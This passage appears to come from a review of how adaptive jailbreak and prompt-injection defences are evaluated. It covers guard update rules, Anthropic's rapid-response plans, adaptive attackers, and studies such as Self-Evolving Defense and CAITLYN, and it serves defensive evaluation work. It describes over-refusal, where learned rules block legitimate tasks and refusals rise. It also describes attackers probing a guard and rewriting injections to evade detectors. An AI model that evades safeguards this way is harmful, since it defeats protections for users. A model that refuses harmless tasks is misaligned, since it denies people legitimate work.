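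The practice rounds helped much less against threats the guard had not yet trained on. The first five updates raised its score on mathematical notation from 58.0 to 68.7, and the sixth, which targeted that threat, raised it to 97.0. In terms of continual adaptive robustness, SESG does well on δ_k but does little to lower the error during the grace period.

Under a written rule, a new version goes live only if its F1 is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier threat. If its F1 on the new threat is below 90, the system generates new training data. In the remaining cases, the version gets a second stage of training by reinforcement learning, with heavier penalties for missed attacks than for false alarms. Two of the six rounds needed this second stage. In the role-play round, it raised the score on the new threat from 93.5 to 98.4 and improved the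 scores on all earlier threats, but the score on mathematical notation, the threat in a later round, fell from 73.2 to 68.7.

The rule compares each version only with the one before it, so a threat's score could fall by the allowed 5 points in every round, or 25 over the five rounds after its own. Nothing like this happened, but comparing each version with the best earlier one would prevent it. The paper doesn't mention separate test data for deciding whether to accept a version. If Sangfor used the published test sets, a version could appear in the table only if its new threat scored at least 95.

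### Checks beyond Sangfor's own traffic

Ming and colleagues added test sets built from three published attacks that use the same techniques, and v6 had an F1 of between 92.4 and 97.1 on them. These sets contain no harmless prompts, so the F1 depends only on how many attacks the guard catches:

share caught = F1 / (2 − F1).

An F1 of 92.4 therefore means the guard missed about 14% of the attacks in that set, which disguise requests in formal logic.

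The amount of forgetting measured on the classical Chinese set also depends on which version is the reference. The guard missed about 11% of these attacks at v1, immediately after its update on classical Chinese, about 5% at v3, and about 11% at v6. Forgetting by v6 therefore seems large relative to v3 but negligible relative to v1. The v3 result looks more like a lucky retraining than protection that the guard later lost.

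The guard maintained its performance on ordinary safety tests. Between v0 and v6, its F1 rose on five of six public benchmarks and fell by 0.2 points on the sixth, a collection from OpenAI. F1 on that benchmark fell by 4 points between v3 and v4 before recovering. The release rule covers only the new threats, so it would not have caught a larger fall. Repeating the six rounds on three other base models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, also produced large gains on the new threats and only small changes elsewhere.

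Sangfor sells the guard, and its employees co-wrote the paper. Outsiders can check some of the paper's claims because the nine test sets are public, but they have to rely on the company for the repair times and for the claim that the system handled 14 of 15 threats. The other was an attack in a language with little training data, which went to staff after the system failed twice.

### When the clock starts

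An SESG update takes 16 hours, or 24 with the second training stage. The 16 hours consist of about 2 hours of staff time to confirm the threat and prepare the examples, 5 hours to generate data, 3 to check and filter it, and 6 to train. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours per threat. Ming and colleagues estimate that an update now takes roughly a fifth as long, though these figures allow anything from 18% to 60% of the manual time.

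Users are exposed for longer than the update takes:

time exposed = time to notice + time to collect examples + time to update + time to release.

The 16 hours exclude the time before staff recognise the threat, and the paper mentions release review as a separate constraint but gives no duration for it. Collecting the required minimum of 30 examples can also cause delay. Suppose a new attack succeeds ten times a day. If staff notice every success, they have 30 examples after three days, but if they notice one in ten, they need a month. In the second case, cutting the update from 90 hours to 16 would shorten the exposure from about 34 days to 31. Sangfor can sometimes avoid the wait by taking examples from sources other than live traffic.

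A benchmark could measure exposure directly by counting successful attacks between an attack's first appearance and the release of the repair. JailbreaksOverTime comes closest to allowing this because its stream is dated, but a tester would have to add realistic delays for noticing attacks, labelling them and releasing the repair.

### What Anthropic has published

Rapid response is one of Anthropic's protections against its models helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company says it aims to reinforce its guards against a newly discovered jailbreak "within days to weeks", depending on the threat. It cites Peng and colleagues' results as an important reason to believe this is feasible.

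A companion document, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), says that adjusting the existing guards "can often be done in 1-10 days", while attacks that expose a fundamental weakness may need new defences that take weeks or months. In the redacted public version, Anthropic states that it has evidence that it can fix many jailbreaks quickly, and that it has effective remedies for the few potentially effective jailbreaks its testers had found.

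Both time ranges are plans, so an outsider can't tell from them how many repairs met them, whether time is counted from an attack's first use or from its discovery, or whether older jailbreaks stayed blocked afterwards. An average repair time would also be hard to interpret, because Anthropic decides how fast to respond partly by how widely known and powerful a jailbreak is. A slow repair may mean that the problem was difficult or that it was not urgent, so repair times would need to be broken down by severity.

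The documents give a reason to think ten days could be fast enough. Anthropic expects that a person without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make such a weapon, so a repair within ten days of the first use would interrupt the project. Anthropic acknowledges that someone might instead get a useful plan quickly and carry it out without the model. Peng and colleagues accept that repair may be inadequate in this kind of case.

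Anthropic also pays outside researchers to report jailbreaks that work across many dangerous questions, and expects the programme to provide data for evaluating how quickly it can patch them. The programme is well suited to this because each report has a date from which to measure patching time. The researchers also work from a set of test questions, so Anthropic could rerun every old jailbreak against every new version of the guard.

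## Attackers who respond to the updated defence

Rerunning old jailbreaks against each new guard shows whether earlier repairs have lasted, but not what happens when an attacker notices that a jailbreak has stopped working and looks for another.

### Why prewritten variants are not enough

The tester wrote the bookshop's radio-play requests without knowing what the updated guard would learn. Suppose the updated guard blocks them all because it detects requests for a detective's closing speech. A customer who keeps getting refusals can work this out. She asks for the opening speech, and the guard allows it. She then asks for a review of the play that criticises the actor cast as the murderer, and the model names the character. The tester's list has no such request because the customer got the idea from probing the updated guard.

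A prewritten test also measures a different quantity. It gives the average success rate over attacks that the tester chose:

ASR on a fixed set = successful attacks / attacks in the set.

An attacker needs only one attack that works, and can base each attempt on the result of the last. The rate that matters is then

ASR within Q attempts = requests that obtain a harmful answer within Q attempts / requests tried.

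If 99 of 100 attack variants fail against a guard, the success rate per variant is 1%. An attacker who can try many variants could still succeed on nearly 100% of requests if the remaining variant works for every request and the attacker finds it in time.

Fixed tests have greatly overstated the strength of published defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks adapted to each defence. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

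Nasr and colleagues argue that a low ASR on a fixed set of attacks means little, because a defence can overfit to such a small set and real attackers will always produce something outside it. On this view, no experiment can prove that a defence is robust, and testers can only try hard to break it and fail. Even then, an automated attacker's failure is weak evidence of robustness. In a subset of their tests, an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants collectively succeeded every time.

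These results don't show how well an adaptive defence would recover, because Nasr and colleagues didn't update the defences after breaking them. They also deliberately gave the attacker ample computing power, since they wanted to know whether a defence could withstand attack at all, rather than how much effort a successful attack would take. A benchmark for adaptive defences needs to measure that effort as well. If an attacker with unlimited attempts can break every version of a guard, the ASR is near 100% before and after each update, even if an update makes attacks much harder. Only a test with a limited number of attempts can detect that improvement.

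### Alternating attacks and updates

A fair test gives both sides a turn:

1. **Update** the defence on its observed examples, producing D1.
2. **Freeze** D1, so that it can't change during the attack.
3. **Attack** D1 with a stated query budget, meaning a maximum number of attempts per harmful request, and a stated level of knowledge about the defence.
4. **Divide** the successful attacks. Use some for the next update and keep the rest back.
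5. **Update** the defence again, producing D2, and freeze it.
6. **Test** D2 on the attacks kept back, then let the attacker develop fresh attacks against D2 with the same query budget.

*JANUS* (2026), which concerns defences for web applications rather than language models, describes a similar procedure. Each round pits an attacker against a fixed defence and ends when the attacker submits its attacks or runs out of queries. Only a newly verified bypass triggers a revision, and the held-out attacks are used only in the final test. The process can also stop after several rounds without a new bypass, but the paper states that this doesn't prove that no bypass exists.

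Freezing the defence during each attack allows each version to be scored separately. If the defence keeps learning during the attack, a low attack success rate could mean that the first version was strong or that it was weak but improved quickly.

Query budgets vary widely. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, twice between updates of the defence, for a total of 3,072 attacks. The attacker in another test, described below, gets five queries per case. Testers also need to define what counts as an attempt, because one paper may count a single message and another a whole conversation.

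Attackers vary just as much in what they know about the system. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect a model's internals, those who see its numerical scores, and those who see only its final output. An attacker facing an adaptive defence might also know the rules the defence has learned or the examples it learned from. A customer who has read the bookshop's list of blocked phrases can avoid them at the first attempt, while one who sees only refusals has to guess which phrases are blocked.

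The attacker may also improve between rounds. If the ASR is higher against D2 than against D1, the update may have failed, or the attacker may have learned from attacking D1. Running the later attacker against D1 as well helps separate these explanations, as in DARWIN's grid of attacker and guard stages. Attackers can also tamper with the observed examples, as Huang and colleagues demonstrated, and a benchmark that supplies only clean examples misses this risk.

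### What to report at each round

Suppose the bookshop runs this test for two rounds of updates, allowing 20 attempts per novel in each attack. The table gives the ASR for each kind of attack and the benign refusal rate.

| Guard | Attacks used in the latest update | Attacks kept back | Fresh attacks, up to 20 attempts | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0% | 15% | 70% | 1.0% |
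| D2 | 0% | 12% | 55% | 1.5% |
| D3 | 0% | 10% | 52% | 4.0% |

At every stage, the guard blocks all the attacks used in its updates. Its results on the kept-back attacks show that it has also learned to block similar ones. But customers who adapt their attacks to D3 can still get the endings of more than half the novels. The last update reduced that share by only three percentage points and more than doubled the refusals.

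The attack success rate at a single budget doesn't show how many attempts the attacker needed, so a report should give the rate at several budgets, such as 1, 5, 20 and 50 attempts. A median number of attempts is less informative on its own because it usually covers only successful attacks. If an update stops all the attacks that would have taken many attempts, the median can fall even though the defence has improved.

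*RvB* (2026) tests a guard that receives new rules after successful attacks. In each round, it measures how often the guard stops the latest attacks, how many turns the attacker needs, and how the guard handles harmless queries. A full evaluation would also test whether the guard still stops attacks from earlier rounds.

A benchmark can't assume that repairs succeed, as a theoretical model can. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a mathematical study of attackers and defenders who move in turn, assumes that the defender fixes every reported vulnerability by the next round and never loses existing protection. The paper notes that both assumptions can fail in practice. A detector may identify a problem that nobody can fix effectively, and a defence may start failing again against an old attack that is still in the test database.

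In the software repair study *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), AI agents take turns patching and attacking software, and the attacker can read each patch. A repair counts only if the software still builds, works properly and passes a security check. The study also tests whether another exploit succeeds after the original one stops working. A jailbreak benchmark could likewise distinguish an update that never blocked the observed attack from one that blocked it but could still be bypassed another way.

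Results from repeated rounds suggest that early updates often help most. *FORK* (2026) alternates four updates to an attacker with four to a guard, then tests every version of the attacker against every version of the guard. After the early improvements, the average ASR against the guard stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%. Three later updates to the attacker raised its success against the current guard by 1.6, 4.7 and 1.6 percentage points. The test used only 65 cases, so these gains amount to about one, three and one extra successes. All 65 cases had also served as training data.

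FORK's full comparison also shows why testers should keep old attackers. The second version of the attacker did better than the fourth against the third updated guard, so a tester who ran only the newest attacker would have underestimated the ASR.

More rounds of defence can coincide with a worse result. In *EvoDefense* (2026), a second round reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of PAIR on Qwen-7B-chat, a small open model, from 8.1% to 2.8%. With AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that builds up a collection of strategies, the ASR was 4.4% after both one and two rounds but 6.6% after five. Reporting the ASR after every round would let developers see when further updates stop helping.

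### Self-Evolving Defense

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi et al., 2026) describes a system that turns successful attacks into written rules. After the model finishes a task, a judge reads the whole exchange. If the judge finds that the model did something harmful, a language model writes a rule describing what to look for and how to respond, and the system files it with related rules. For each new request, the system selects up to three relevant rules, along with any more general rules above them, and adds them to the model's instructions without changing its weights.

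Le and colleagues tested the system on HarmBench with AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, both of which revise their prompts after seeing the defended model's responses. The table compares the attack success rate (ASR) against the system with the rates against an undefended model and the best of four other defences.

| Target model | Attack | No defence | Best other defence | Self-Evolving Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
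| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

The advantage is much clearer on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model that was easiest to attack, where the reductions are 5.5-fold and 6.4-fold. On the two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, the reductions range from 1.8-fold to 4.3-fold, and in two of the four comparisons the system beat the best alternative by less than two percentage points.

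Le and colleagues left the stronger models out of their table of results on fixed attacks because attack success rates were already very low without a defence. Adaptive attacks, which respond to the target, succeeded against the same models between 16% and 30% of the time. A benchmark can therefore use adaptive attacks to measure defences when fixed attacks succeed too rarely to be useful.

Much of the benefit seems to come from writing general rules. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the target, recalling stored attacks without writing rules reduced AutoDAN-Turbo's ASR from 98% to 42.3%. Turning the attacks into rules reduced it to 28.1%, and organising related rules under more general ones reduced it to 17.8%.

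#### Was the memory frozen?

In the main test, the defence started with no rules and kept learning throughout the attack. The 17.8% therefore averages results from early requests, when the defence's memory was empty, and later ones, when it was fuller. It is a reasonable estimate of how much harm gets through while the system learns, but it isn't the ASR of any particular version of the defence.

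A separate experiment froze the memory after the first 100 requests and let X-Teaming continue attacking GLM-5.2. The cumulative ASR was 23.4% with no defence, 13.4% with the frozen memory and 9.4% when the memory kept growing. The frozen memory therefore provided most of the reduction achieved by the growing memory.

The difference between 13.4% and 9.4% probably understates the value of continued learning, because the rates include the first 100 requests, when both versions were still learning. If the stream had 320 requests, as the AutoDAN-Turbo test did, the gap over the last 220 would be about six percentage points instead of four.

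This control comes close to the first three steps of the protocol, but Le and colleagues did not then update the frozen version on the attacks that beat it and give the attacker another turn. They ran the control on GLM-5.2, so it doesn't show how much of the larger improvement on DeepSeek-V4-Flash would remain after a freeze. The attackers saw only the model's responses, and an attacker who could read the rules might do better.

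The paper also reports how many attempts the attacks took. On one stream of 100 requests, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 98 against undefended DeepSeek-V4-Flash, after a median of 3 attempts. Against the full defence, it succeeded on 10, after a median of 11.5. The earliest successes came while the memory was still empty.

Oddly, 10% is well below the 17.8% for the full set of requests. A defence that learns should tend to have a lower ASR on a longer stream, because the early successes make up a smaller share of the total. The requests may have differed in difficulty, or the runs may have varied. Reporting the ASR for each successive block of requests would help explain the difference.

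#### One model as agent and judge

The same base model answers the requests and, in a separate call, judges whether its answers were harmful. A different grader produces the published ASRs, so the model can't improve its reported score by judging its own answers harmless.

The shared model could still limit what the defence learns. If the model gives a harmful answer because it fails to detect the danger, it may miss the danger again when it acts as judge. The system would then write no rule, and an attacker could keep using the same method. Le and colleagues did not test whether a better judge would help.

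They did check whether the base model alone explains the results. GuardAgent, another defence, used the same model to check the agent's actions but left the ASRs on DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 87.8% and 47.4%. This suggests that the accumulated rules, the judge's view of the whole exchange, or both explain the lower ASRs.

The judge's mistakes can also produce rules that block harmless behaviour. On the harmless tasks in AgentHarm, a benchmark for AI agents, a frozen set of rules lowered the average task score from 66.9% to 64.7% and raised the refusal rate from 0% to 5.1%. The score fell further, to 63.1%, when the defence kept learning during those tasks. Le and colleagues found that the judge had marked some legitimate tasks as harmful because they involved steps that looked suspicious, and the new rules then blocked similar tasks.

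### CAITLYN

*CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an attacker can read the rules a defence has learned. The defence protects AI agents from prompt injections. When an injection gets past the existing library of detectors, a language model proposes new detectors, and a program tests them before they enter the library.

Liang and colleagues first updated the system on attacks from a collection of 200 injections in nine families. Four new rules passed the checks, and the attack success rate on the collection, including the 100 cases set aside for learning, fell from 77–80% to about 39% on three agents. Almost all of the improvement came from three families, and attacks from several others succeeded nearly as often as before.

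A language model, acting as the attacker, then rewrote the injections that the updated system had blocked. It could read the source code of the four new rules and query the system up to five times per case, learning each time only whether the system had blocked the text. Of 113 blocked cases, 38 got through after rewriting.

The attacker's overall evasion rate was 34%, but this includes 50 cases in which it could not have succeeded. The test required every rewrite to keep the original attack's target, such as a particular web address, and in those 50 cases the target itself matched a rule. In the other 63 cases, the attacker evaded detection 60% of the time. A real attacker might be able to register a new address, so the 34% could be too low.

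Liang and colleagues gave all 38 cases that had evaded detection back to the system. One more update added one rule and restored detection of all of them, while the false positive rate rose from 0.4% to 2.0%. Liang and colleagues conclude that the system can quickly close the gaps that adaptive attackers find.

The 38 cases used to test the new rule were the same ones used to create it. CAITLYN also accepts a new rule only if it detects every attack sample supplied for that update, so any accepted rule would have scored perfectly on this test. The experiment therefore shows only that the system found a rule covering all 38 known cases, with some added false positives, and not that the rule would stop a new attack.

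To find out, Liang and colleagues could have used half of the evading cases for the update and tested on the other half. They could also have let the attacker read the new rule and try again with another five queries. They report neither test. The figures also measure only whether the system flagged the text. No agent received the rewritten injections, so some of the 38 might have failed even without detection.

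The size of the increase in false positives is uncertain, because the published rates suggest a test pool of only 250 harmless texts, of which the detector would have flagged one before the update and five after. But several more updates with similar increases could make the detector impractical, even if each one blocked all the attacks observed before it.

Another experiment in the paper better indicates how far CAITLYN's updates generalise. Liang and colleagues introduced the nine families one at a time, let the system learn from some cases in each and tested it on 100 held-out cases. Its detection rate on these rose from 16% to 30%, with no increase in false positives. All 14 additional detections came from two of the nine families, ledger updates and follow-up emails, where the system went from catching none of the held-out cases to catching all of them.
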